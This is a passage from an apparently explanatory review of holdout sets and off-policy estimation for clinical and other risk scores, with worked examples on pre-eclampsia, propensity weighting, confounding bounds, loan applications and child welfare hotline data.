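The simpler method gives a best holdout size of 12,684 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556, and the more flexible method gives 13,313. The first is about 3% of the pregnancies in the five years, or roughly one in six of those in the final year. The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women in the holdout and 2.034% for women with a score. This difference amounts to about 41 extra cases in the holdout, out of 8,177 expected in the whole population.

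The exact size of the holdout matters little, because the total number of expected cases hardly changes near the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had put the best size at 10,271 in a 2023 draft, with almost the same number of expected cases (8,172).

The gap between the two risks is less certain. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. They also took the two risks from different groups of women. About 2.7% developed pre-eclampsia in the study used for women without a score, compared with about 2.5% in the data used for women with a score.

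Their assumptions let us compare both on the same basis. Without a score, about 20% of future cases are among women whom doctors give aspirin, and in the calculation aspirin prevents 63% of those cases. (The text gives 63% as the share of risk that remains, but in the formula 37% remains.) Usual care therefore prevents about 12.6% of cases. Applying this reduction to the lower rate gives a risk without a score of about 2.15%, so the gap shrinks from 0.32 percentage points to about 0.12. The holdout would have about 15 extra cases rather than 41. Less harm from withholding the score also favours a larger holdout, but it means that the score does less good than the published figures suggest.

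### Is it fair to withhold a useful score?

The women who suffer these extra cases, whether there are 41 or 15, are not the ones who benefit from the next model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because without a holdout everyone may get a misleading score. In their deliberately exaggerated example, a group of women has a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under usual care, which already includes aspirin for some of them. A good score leads doctors to treat nearly all of them, and the risk falls to 2%. A naive refit then estimates their risk at 2%, so doctors stop taking even their old precautions and the risk rises to 70%, which is higher than if the score had never existed.

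Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, are more cautious, although two of them helped develop the method. They think a better total outcome may not be enough to justify a holdout, particularly without consent. A doctor has a duty to the patient being treated, which includes using an accurate score if there is one, but a regulator responsible for the whole population could reasonably prefer the holdout.

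Researchers usually justify random assignment in medical trials by clinical equipoise, meaning that doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. A holdout cannot rely on this for long, because once the score has proved useful, patients in the holdout get worse care, and if the score proves useless, there is no reason to keep using it. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout has a different purpose from a trial, because it maintains a standard of care that would otherwise decline. This explains why a holdout is valuable, but the two groups still don't get equally good care. The case for a holdout therefore depends on the harm to each patient in it being small.

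Holding out only patients who consent biases the data, because people who volunteer for research differ from those who don't. This happened with the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A model trained on volunteers may be less accurate for the groups that volunteer least. In Britain, researchers do not always need consent to train a model on health records, and doctors do not need it to use one. But Chislett and colleagues think that withholding something useful from a patient for other people's benefit may require consent. They would consider a holdout without consent only where the predicted outcome is not an immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. Patients would reasonably expect their doctor to use an available score, and they may lose trust in the health service if they learn that it secretly withheld one.

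Chislett and colleagues compare two scores to show that whether a holdout is defensible depends on the setting. SPARRA predicts emergency admissions over the coming year, and a family doctor has many other sources of information about the patient. Withholding the score is therefore unlikely to do immediate harm, and a holdout is defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to signs of sepsis. Sepsis can kill quickly, so missing an alert could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent. Chislett and colleagues would rule out a holdout here, with or without consent.

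In the size formula, the best holdout shrinks towards zero as k, the harm of having no score, becomes very large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues name tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as easier cases for a holdout, because the outcomes are not life-threatening and doctors often manage well without a score. A biased score also does the most harm where withholding it would be most dangerous, so a hospital with a sepsis alarm has a strong reason to avoid naive refitting but no acceptable way to run a holdout.

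### Sharing the burden

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would draw a new holdout at random before each update, which spreads the burden. Few women would be in the pre-eclampsia holdout twice, since it includes only about 3% of pregnancies in any five-year period. But SPARRA covers most of the Scottish population and produces new scores every month, so the same people would face repeated draws. A health service could excuse anyone who had already been in a holdout. Because the earlier holdouts were random, this would not distort the next one much, although newcomers would be slightly over-represented and the analysis would have to allow for that.

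Another option is to withhold the score from whole clinics or hospitals chosen at random. Every patient in a clinic then gets the same standard of care, and no doctor has to ignore a score that is available for the next patient. But care would depend on where people live, and a few clinics may not represent the whole country. Clinics could take turns going without the score, which would share the burden more evenly.

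### When clinicians have learned from the score

A holdout is supposed to show what happens without the score, but doctors who have used a score for years may remember which patients scored as high-risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this. If what doctors learned from the score lasts, the researchers count it as drift, because usual care has changed and the new model should reflect that.

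This is consistent with their target, but it can bring back a milder form of the original problem. If experience with the score leads doctors to treat more patients even when no score is available, the outcome without the score falls, and so does the next score. A doctor who takes the score as a measure of need will then think patients need treatment less, even though their need hasn't changed.

Using separate groups of doctors for the two sets of patients, for example by choosing whole clinics, would reduce the contamination, but only if the doctors without scores forget what they learned before the next period. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest that it may sometimes be reasonable to give patients in the holdout a stand-in score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which scores are real. Doctors would then not react to a missing score, but the health service would be withholding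 information from its own staff as well as from patients.

### Holdouts in clinical use

Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdouts were not yet standard, and there seems to be no published example of a hospital or health service retraining a clinical score on data from one. Outside medicine, some lenders already approve some applicants at random, and some payment companies let through a few transactions they would normally block.

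Health and welfare services have more often withheld scores to find out whether using them helps. One trial in Wales gave family practices a score that predicts emergency admissions, introducing it in stages and in random order. Researchers have also run a randomised trial of a child welfare score. Such trials already record outcomes for people without scores, so their data could also help train the next model.

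The closest clinical example is *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction in oncology* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022), which tested a model at the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah. The model predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 60 days, and the hospital wanted to offer some of them acute care at home. The researchers randomly assigned 1,236 patients to a "hold out" group of 633 and a "deliverable" group of 603. Of the patients the model rated high-risk, 22% went to an emergency department, compared with 7% overall.

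Coombs and colleagues used the holdout to check the model's accuracy and did not retrain the model on it. The holdout would have provided little data for training a new model. At a rate of 7%, only about 44 of the 633 patients would have had an emergency visit, whereas the original model was trained on data from 5,139 patients.

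## Can logged decisions replace a holdout?

The Utah holdout contained only about 44 emergency visits, but an organisation that has used a score for years may have records of hundreds of thousands of past decisions. A policy is any rule for choosing what to do in each case, and off-policy estimation uses data logged under one policy to estimate the outcomes another would have produced. The outcome under the policy "never act" is Y⁰, so if the estimate is sound, a hospital can train a model of untreated risk without withholding treatment from anyone.

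### Three conditions

Coston and colleagues list three conditions that let an analyst recover untreated risk from records. One of them, consistency, means that the recorded outcome of a case is its potential outcome under the decision it received, so the recorded outcome of an untreated case is its Y⁰. Consistency fails if the decision in one case changes the outcome in another, as when vaccinating one person protects the neighbours. Coston and colleagues think consistency is reasonable for hotline calls, because investigating one family is unlikely to affect another.

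The next condition is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the decision must be unrelated to Y⁰ among cases with the same recorded features. This condition cannot be verified from the log, and it fails if staff act on danger signs they do not record.

Positivity means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the decision under study. Estimating untreated risk requires π(X) < 1, which means that staff leave some cases of every kind untreated. Without positivity, a model's prediction is what *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) calls "pure extrapolation", because it rests on assumptions about the model's form rather than on data.

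If all three conditions hold, then

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

If there is no unmeasured confounding, the analyst can look only at untreated cases. Consistency means she can use their recorded outcomes, and positivity means that untreated cases exist.

### Three ways to estimate untreated risk

Suppose a log contains 1,000 cases of two types, A and B. Staff left most type A cases alone and acted on most type B cases.

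| | Cases | Untreated | Bad outcomes among the untreated | Untreated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Type B | 500 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | |

If staff had treated no one, 50 type A and 250 type B cases would have ended badly, or 30% of all cases. The raw rate among untreated cases is only 18% (90 of 500) because most of them were of the safer type.

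An outcome model corrects this by estimating the untreated risk for each type of case and averaging over all cases, including those that staff acted on. The model's estimate, m(X), is 10% for type A and 50% for type B. The types are equally common, so the average is 30%.

Inverse-propensity weighting does not need a model of outcomes. Staff left 80% of type A cases alone, so each untreated one stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 cases. Each untreated type B case stands for 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted estimate is therefore

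(40/0.8 + 50/0.2) / 1,000 = (50 + 250) / 1,000 = 30%

The general formula, for n cases, is

(1/n) × Σ (1 − T) × Y / (1 − π(X))

This works because a case with features X goes untreated with probability 1 − π(X), and dividing the untreated outcome by that probability cancels it. Cases with features X therefore contribute E[Y⁰ | X] on average.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts with the outcome model's prediction for every case and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model makes on untreated cases:

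(1/n) × Σ [ m(X) + (1 − T) × (Y − m(X)) / (1 − π(X)) ]

Suppose the outcome model is useless and predicts 18% for everyone. It predicts 72 bad outcomes among the 400 untreated type A cases, which is 32 too many, and 18 among the 100 untreated type B cases, which is 32 too few. The weighted correction is −32 × 1.25 + 32 × 5 = 120 cases, or 12 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 18% to 30%.

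If the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that staff left half the cases of each type untreated, the estimate is still 30%. The model's errors on untreated cases add up to zero within each type, so the wrong weights have no effect.

| Errors | Outcome model | Inverse-propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model predicts 18% for everyone | 18% | 30% | 30% |
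| Analyst assumes half of each type went untreated | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| Both of these errors | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Smaller errors in both, for type B only | 25% | 25% | 29% |

In the last row, the model predicts 40% for type B instead of 50%, and the analyst thinks staff left 25% of those cases alone instead of 20%. Each simple method's estimate is 5 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 1 point too low. Dudík, Langford and Li prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that its bias is the average product of the two errors. Here the outcome error is −0.10 and the relative error in the weights is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. Their product is −0.02, and it applies to half of the cases, so the average is −0.01.

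The guarantee of double robustness is weaker than it sounds, because an analyst working with real records rarely gets either the outcome model or the model of which outcomes are recorded exactly right. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) warns that, in general, observed data alone cannot give a strongly robust estimate of the average outcome for cases whose outcomes are missing. In the paper's simulations, none of the doubly robust methods tested did better than a simple outcome model when both models were moderately wrong.

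Correcting for the mix of cases can reverse a conclusion. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive operation in 83%. But doctors had mostly given the less invasive operation to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. Open surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting both groups to match the mix of stone sizes among all 700 patients gives success rates of 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other operation.

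### When staff almost always act

If staff had left only 1% of type B cases alone (5 out of 500), each of those five would count as 100 cases. The weighted estimate for the whole log would be 25% if two of the five ended badly and 35% if three did, so one person's outcome would change it by 10 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate would change by the same amount, even with a perfect outcome model.

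A good outcome model helps more when propensities are moderate. Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets by keeping only one randomly chosen piece of feedback per example. The linear outcome model was badly biased. The other two methods were unbiased because the propensities were known, and the doubly robust estimates varied less of the two.

The usual remedy for huge weights is to cap them, which is called clipping. With a cap of 20, the two estimates above become 9% and 11%. They are much steadier, but both are far below the true 30%. A lower cap generally reduces variance but increases bias.

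Clipping biases estimates of untreated risk in a dangerous direction, making the cases that staff almost always treat look safer than they are. Naive retraining produces the same error.

Bottou and colleagues drop the cases with extreme weights and report how much this could change the estimate. If we drop type B, type A alone contributes 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 cases, or 5%. Type B makes up half of the log, and its untreated risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall untreated risk must lie between 5% and 55%. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it holds even if staff acted on every type B case.

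The method also separates uncertainty due to a small sample from uncertainty due to decisions that are rare or absent in the log. Collecting more data in the same way will narrow the range in the first case, but in the second the organisation has to change how it makes decisions.

Fixed rules are common in industry. In an advertising auction, the highest bidder always wins, so every other advertisement has a propensity of zero. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance constraints often prevent companies from randomising these auctions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) reports that large ranking systems often follow fixed rules too, because choosing randomly among so many items is inefficient and risky.

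Tanaka and colleagues get round this by relying on users behaving unpredictably. A website may always show the same list, but people click on different items in it. The method weights each click by how likely it would be under the new ranking compared with the old one. The resulting estimate is unbiased if every relevant item had some chance of a click and what users do after clicking depends only on the item they chose. The method has no obvious counterpart for a doctor who always prescribes a drug above a certain score, since the patient does not pick from a list.

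Changes in the rules over time can also help. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, consider a system that always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday. If the two days bring the same number and kind of visitors, the log is as useful as one from a system that chose between the advertisements by coin toss. Similarly, a hospital that lowered its treatment cut-off from 0.40 to 0.30 in July would have both treated and untreated patients with scores between those values. But the comparison assumes that patients and their care were otherwise the same before and after July, and it provides no information about patients who scored above 0.40.

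### When nobody recorded the propensities

When a company's software makes the choice, the company can record the probability of that choice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) reports that technology firms still do not do this as standard practice. Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation when a catalogue is large, and many systems can draw an item at random without calculating its probability.

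They propose a record that is easier to collect, consisting of one item the system could have shown but did not, and the ratio of the two items' probabilities. A chatbot's developer could get this by asking the model for a second answer to the same question. Chance decided which of the two answers the user saw, so the comparison is sound even if unrecorded facts about the user affected both. The result describes the answers as the system writes them, so if its friendly answers also tend to be longer, the estimated effect of friendliness includes the effect of length.

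When people make the decisions, there is no probability to record, so the analyst has to estimate this probability, or propensity, from the features of past cases. Strehl and colleagues do this for advertising logs and replace any estimate below a chosen floor with the floor itself. This limits the effect of small errors, such as estimating a propensity at 1% when it is really 2%, which doubles the weight. But a call worker's decision may depend on a tone of voice that no feature captures, in which case the estimated propensity is wrong and more data cannot fix it.

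### Adding a little randomness

On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, an advertisement needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For part of Bing's traffic, Bottou and colleagues multiplied this minimum by a random number on each page. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks, they collected data from 22 million pages.

They reweighted those pages to estimate how clicks and revenue would have changed if Bing had raised or lowered the minimum for everyone. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which Bing had actually lowered it by about 18%. Compared with pages without randomness, the experiment slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

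An ordinary trial compares versions that someone has built and deployed, whereas analysts could use this log to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the data was collected, such as what would happen with a different minimum for each kind of search. However, the estimates became very uncertain outside the range the random multipliers covered. They also left out slower reactions, such as users learning to ignore advertisements or advertisers changing their bids.

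A hospital could randomise its treatment cut-off in the same way. This would change the decision only for patients near the cut-off, for whom doctors have the least reason to be sure whether to treat. But the hospital would learn nothing about patients far above the cut-off.

To learn about those patients, the hospital must sometimes leave them untreated. Suppose staff would otherwise treat all 500 type B cases, but leave a random 25 untreated. The estimate of type B's untreated risk would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. If treatment lowers the risk from 50% to 10%, leaving those 25 untreated would lead to about 10 extra bad outcomes. Leaving 100 untreated would halve the standard error but lead to about 40 extra bad outcomes. This is a small holdout of the treatment itself, and it raises the same ethical problem as withholding a score, but more acutely.

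The best way to randomise depends on what the organisation wants to learn. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that choosing uniformly among all options is safest when nothing is known in advance, but it can require far more data than necessary. They simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend, where the goal was to evaluate a system that would show only the ten best. A log that concentrated on promising items needed 1,000 observations to match the accuracy of 100,000 from uniform choices, because the new system would never show most of the items. A risk score has to be right for every kind of case, so its developers cannot leave out cases that look unpromising.

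### Learning a decision rule

Instead of evaluating one rule, such as never acting, a company may want to search thousands of possible rules for the best one. It could estimate each rule's average loss from the log by weighting each logged decision by the new rule's probability of making it divided by the old rule's, then pick the rule with the lowest estimate. These estimates are reliable for rules that resemble the old one, but for rules that differ from it they depend on a few heavily weighted cases, so if the company compares enough rules, a bad one will get a very low estimated loss by chance.

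Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, therefore penalise uncertainty. Their method chooses the rule that minimises

estimated loss with clipped weights + λ × √(variance / n)

The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and a larger λ makes the choice of rule more cautious. Suppose one rule has an estimated failure rate of 20% with a standard error of 1 point, and another has an estimated rate of 15% with a standard error of 10 points. With λ = 1, they score 21 and 25, so the method picks the first rule even though its estimated failure rate is higher.

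The scale of the losses matters too. If the best possible loss is zero, a rule that never agrees with any logged decision gets an estimated loss of zero and looks perfect. Swaminathan and Joachims rescale losses to run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), so that such a rule gets the worst score. Their method outperformed existing ones in tests on several classification problems. But they note that if some options never appear in the log, learning may settle on an inferior rule however much data there is.

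Companies mostly use off-policy methods to decide which candidate systems to test live. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) still calls A/B testing, which randomly assigns users to one system or another, the gold standard for comparing systems. It adds that off-policy methods can make these tests more efficient when the two systems often make the same choice.

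### Learning a score for people to read

A good decision rule does not need accurate probabilities. Suppose any case with an untreated risk above 30% is worth acting on. A model that gives type A a risk of 25% and type B a risk of 35% leads to the right decision for both. But someone who reads those figures will think type B is only slightly more dangerous, when its true risk is five times as high. Coston and colleagues draw this distinction because most research on logged decisions aims to produce a rule, whereas a hotline worker makes her own decisions and needs an accurate estimate of risk.

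The simplest way to train such a score is to fit a model to the untreated cases alone. Weighting those cases matters more when the model is crude. A model that can represent the true pattern will learn 10% for type A and 50% for type B with or without weights. A model too simple to tell the types apart will predict 18% for everyone without weights and 30% with them. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared ways of learning from partial feedback on more than 500 datasets. Fitting a predictor with inverse-propensity weights tended to do better than the alternatives they tried, but they used simple linear models and judged the results by decisions, not by the accuracy of the probabilities.

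Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, also examined the probabilities. The experiment used small language models that pick one of several answers, such as the topic of a bank customer's question. A simulated log recorded only whether the chosen answer was right. Yuan compared training on every logged choice, right or wrong, with the common practice of training only on the right ones.

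After 5,000 interactions on the banking questions, the model trained on every choice was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the success-only model, and its probabilities were more reliable. In one run, when the success-only model was at least 95% confident in an answer, it was wrong about 6% of the time. The model trained on every choice was that confident less often, and was wrong in 1.4% of those cases. Propensity weights made no difference. The log was favourable, though, because the software made some choices uniformly at random and no hidden facts influenced its choices. Of the wrong answers in the log, 58% were not the model's first choice and were logged only because the software sometimes chose at random.

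A score of untreated risk also needs a suitable test. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which acting removed 90% of the risk, so the observed rate of bad outcomes was 17% even though the untreated risk was 40%. When they tested against observed outcomes, an ordinary model wrongly appeared better than one trained on untreated cases. A doubly robust test came closest to the true performance of both models, and they have also applied it to a real hotline model.

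### Adyen's payments experiment

Adyen, a payments company, can adjust a transaction in various ways to make a bank more likely to authorise it. It learns only whether the version it sent succeeded. Its usual system picks the version with the highest predicted chance of success and occasionally tries one at random.

Vangara and Egg (2024), in *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*, report a four-week test of an alternative called SquareCB, which explores likelier options more often. If there are K options, it chooses each option other than the best with probability

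1 / (K + γ × gap)

where the gap is the difference between that option's predicted chance of success and the best one's. A larger γ means less exploration. Suppose three options have predicted success rates of 95%, 94% and 80%, and γ is 1,000. SquareCB tries the 94% option 7.7% of the time and the 80% option 0.65% of the time. A system that explores uniformly in 6% of cases would try each of them 2% of the time.

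The test compared several versions of SquareCB with uniform exploration at 1%, 4% and 6%, and gave each variant 5% of the traffic. The best SquareCB version raised overall performance by 0.1%. SquareCB did 11% better when the systems tried something other than the best option, but 0.33% worse when they used the best option. Vangara and Egg attribute the worse result partly to an imperfect prediction model and partly to a different mix of transactions. The nominal rates overstated how much the uniform systems explored, because a random pick is sometimes the best option. At a nominal 1%, only 0.7% of transactions received an option other than the best one.

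When Adyen trained new models on the logged data, a model trained on the SquareCB data performed 0.2% worse than one trained on the uniform exploration data, although both then ran with the same kind of uniform exploration. Under uniform exploration, 87.4% of the logged transactions had succeeded, compared with 93.5% under SquareCB. Vangara and Egg think the SquareCB data contained too few failures for the model to learn what to avoid. They describe a cycle in which a better system produces worse training data for the next one, and the weaker system that results explores more, which improves the data again.

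The better system collected less information about poor options, so this is a problem of selective labels rather than altered outcomes. Both gains and losses were small, and the experiment does not show that data from uneven exploration are unusable. Adyen trained its models without propensity weights, even though SquareCB calculates the probabilities, and Vangara and Egg left weighting for future work. Weighting might have helped, but Yuan's results suggest that this is not certain. The weights would also have been large. In the example above, the 80% option would have a weight of 153, compared with 50 under uniform exploration. Weighting also cannot supply the failures that SquareCB avoided, because it only rebalances those already in the log.

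### Estimating the outcome without the score

Logs are best suited to estimating the outcome without the action. They can also yield the outcome without the score, but only if the analyst knows π₀(X), the chance that staff would act if they had no score. The analyst then weights each untreated case by (1 − π₀(X)) / (1 − π(X)) and each treated case by π₀(X) / π(X). For example, if staff without a score would act on half of type B cases, an untreated type B case would count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and a treated one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times.

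Records from before the score existed could supply π₀, but they go out of date as medical practice changes. The alternative is to watch some staff work without the score. This is also a holdout, but it could be much shorter because it only has to record what doctors decide, which takes days, and the log could supply what happens to patients afterwards. For a ten-year heart-risk score, nobody would have to go without a score for a decade. However, the hospital would have to assume that its records contain every important reason for its doctors' decisions, an assumption that a full randomized holdout does not require.

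## How far do unrecorded reasons for decisions bias the logs?

The earlier estimate of 30% was correct because the log contained every fact that affected both the decision and the outcome. Real records rarely contain all of those facts. Suppose that in the same 1,000 cases, half of the type B cases show an obvious danger that staff notice but don't record.

| | Cases | Left alone | Bad outcomes among those left alone | Untreated risk |
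|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Type B, visible danger | 250 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Type B, no visible danger | 250 | 75 | 15 | 20% |

The log does not distinguish the two kinds of type B. It contains 100 untreated cases, of which 35 ended badly, so the untreated risk appears to be 35%. The true figure is 50%, because staff mostly left the safer cases alone. Inverse-propensity weighting gives

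(40/0.8 + 35/0.2) / 1,000 = (50 + 175) / 1,000 = 22.5%

for the whole log, when the truth is still 30%. The outcome model and the doubly robust estimator also give 22.5%. Double robustness is no help, because both models fit the log perfectly. Staff did leave 20% of type B cases alone, and 35% of those did end badly.

### Why the log cannot reveal the error

Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias. With 100 untreated type B cases, the 35% estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 such cases, the standard error would be about half a point, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 36%.

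Testing the model on cases kept back from training does not reveal the bias either, because staff chose which of those cases to leave untreated in the same way. About 35% of the untreated cases will end badly, as the model predicts.

No other test on the log alone can show whether the hidden danger exists, because two different situations would produce the same log if the treated cases turned out equally well in both. In one, the hidden danger exists, and 215 of the 400 type B cases that staff treated (54%) would have ended badly without treatment. In the other, there is no hidden danger, staff chose at random which type B cases to treat, and 35% of those they treated would have ended badly without treatment. The situations differ only in how the treated cases would have ended if left alone, which nobody observed.

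### Limiting the hidden difference

One response is to report a range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, split the risk into a part that the log shows and a part that it does not. In the notation used so far,

E[Y⁰ | X] = m(X) + π(X) × δ(X)

Here m(X) is the risk among cases staff left alone, π(X) is the share they acted on, and δ(X) is how much higher the untreated risk is among the cases they acted on. For type B the sum is 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.1875 = 0.50. The analyst can get the 0.35 and the 0.80 from the log, but has to make an assumption about δ.

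If there is no unmeasured confounding, δ is zero. If the analyst assumes nothing, the 400 treated cases could all have ended well without action, or all badly, so the risk for type B could be anywhere from 7% to 87%. Rambachan and colleagues let her choose limits between these extremes. For example, she can limit Γ, the untreated risk of the cases staff acted on divided by the risk of similar-looking cases they left alone.

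| Assumed limits on Γ | Untreated risk of type B |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 35% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 35% to 49% |
| 1 to 2 | 35% to 63% |
| None | 7% to 87% |

The true ratio is about 1.54, so an analyst who assumed it was at most 1.5 would be slightly wrong, and she could not detect the error from the log.

A substitute outcome can sometimes supply the limits. For instance, a bank may know whether the applicants it refused defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 6% of them did, and that the card and loan outcomes disagree for 10% of borrowers. If they disagree equally often among refused applicants, between 4% and 16% of those applicants would have defaulted on the loan. This replaces a guess about Γ with the assumption that the disagreement rate is the same in both groups, which may be easier to defend, although the bank can't check it.

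### The Australian loan applications

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third ended in a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. An application could fail to become a loan because the bank refused it or because the applicant turned down the offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere that the bank's records would not show.

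The researchers compared an ordinary score, trained on borrowers alone, with a cautious one that used the top of the range when Γ could be as high as 2. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants under each score, 10.1% of all applications would get a different decision.

They also asked whether the ordinary score was less accurate for poorer people. Among borrowers, its error was 0.169 for those below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. As the permitted Γ rises, the range of possible errors for each group widens. The two ranges first meet at 1.69, the breakdown level, which is the amount of hidden difference at which the data no longer rule out equal accuracy. A reader who is confident that applicants without a loan were at most 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers can therefore conclude that the score is less accurate for poorer people, but a reader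 who thinks they might have been twice as likely cannot.

That reasoning is useful, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The paper calls these figures mean squared errors, but they look like the square roots of mean squared errors, since a score that gave everyone a 2% risk would have a mean squared error of only about 0.02. That correction would leave the breakdown level unchanged. When defaults are this rare, the error mostly reflects how common they are, so the gap may largely mean that poorer borrowers default more often. The score ranked borrowers about equally well in both groups.

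The analysis also assumes that applicants without loans were at least as risky as similar borrowers. This is plausible for people the bank refused. But those who found a cheaper loan elsewhere may have been safer, and a lower limit of 1 rules that out.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts and hotlines sometimes assign cases to staff more or less at random. Each decision-maker then sees a similar mix of cases, even in the facts that nobody records, so comparing their results gives information that the pooled log lacks.

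*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such differences in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants before trial, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 70, and 11 fail to return. The analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the algorithm's risk score and removes the 20 riskiest, which leaves 70. If 10 of those 20 failed to return, 8 failures remain, fewer than the strict judge's 11, so the algorithm chose better. Every outcome in this comparison is on record, and it does not matter what the judges saw. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions.

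But the comparison tests the algorithm as an addition to the lenient judge's decisions, so it cannot show whether the algorithm could safely have released some of the ten defendants whom even she jailed.

Random assignment can also narrow the range for untreated risk. Suppose one hotline worker handles half of the type B cases and a stricter colleague handles the rest.

| | Cases | Left alone with visible danger | Left alone without it | Bad outcomes among those left alone |
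|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient worker | 250 | 25 | 60 | 32 of 85 (38%) |
| Strict worker | 250 | 0 | 15 | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The analyst cannot see the two middle columns separately, but she can see that the lenient worker's untreated cases did worse. If the log held every relevant fact and chance had decided who got which case, the two rates should be about the same. A persistent difference is a sign of unrecorded reasons, although a difference in only 15 cases could easily be luck.

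Of the lenient worker's 250 cases, 32 ended badly without action, and the untreated outcome of another 165 is unknown. The untreated risk of type B must therefore lie between 13% and 79%. This is only a modest improvement on the 7% to 87% range from the pooled log. Data from a worker who acted on very few cases would narrow the range much further.

Some economists extrapolate to an imaginary decision-maker who never acts. The strict worker leaves 6% of her cases alone, and 1.2% of all her cases are left alone and end badly. For her lenient colleague, the figures are 34% and 12.8%. A straight line through those two points reaches 40% when a worker leaves every case alone. That is closer to the true 50% than the log's 35%, but still too low, because the cases staff are most reluctant to leave alone are also the most dangerous.

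These methods fail if a worker affects outcomes other than through the decision, for instance if the lenient worker also gives families better advice. They also can't help when all the decision-makers agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people look so risky that no decision-maker would take a chance on them, so their outcomes never enter the data. An algorithm's confidence can't replace those outcomes, because nobody can check it on those cases.

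### Facts the score is not allowed to use

The problem is easier to solve if the log records the danger but the score cannot use it. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this situation, in which the training data contain every relevant reason but some are unavailable or off limits when the score is calculated. A hotline may record its calls but lack software that can analyse them while the worker is deciding. An agency may suspect that race influenced past decisions but be unwilling to use race in a score.

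The usual practice is to drop such facts before training, which gives the biased figure of 35% for type B in the example. Guessing the missing fact from the available features does not remove the bias.

The remedy has two stages. The analyst first uses all the facts to estimate untreated risk, which gives 80% for cases with visible danger and 20% for the others. She then trains the final score to predict these estimates from the permitted features alone, using every type B case, treated or not. Half of these cases have an estimate of 80% and half have 20%, so the score predicts the correct average, 50%. The method also has a doubly robust version.

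The final score does not need the danger sign, so it can also be simple enough for staff to understand, even if the first-stage models are complicated. In one set of simulations, the mean squared error was 16.6 with the usual practice, 12.3 with the two-stage method and 11.1 with the doubly robust version. However, the usual practice sometimes did best when there was little confounding and the models were noisy.

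They also tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The task was to predict which families would be offered services if a worker opened an investigation. Race and the allegations made in the call were available during training but not when scoring a call. The usual practice had an error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one.

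Those errors are also estimates, and they rely on the same assumption that the data contain every relevant reason. If workers also reacted to something missing from the record of the allegations, both the scores and the test would be biased. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the approach to give a range for each prediction, and states that its assumptions are untestable.

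### Checking logs against experiments

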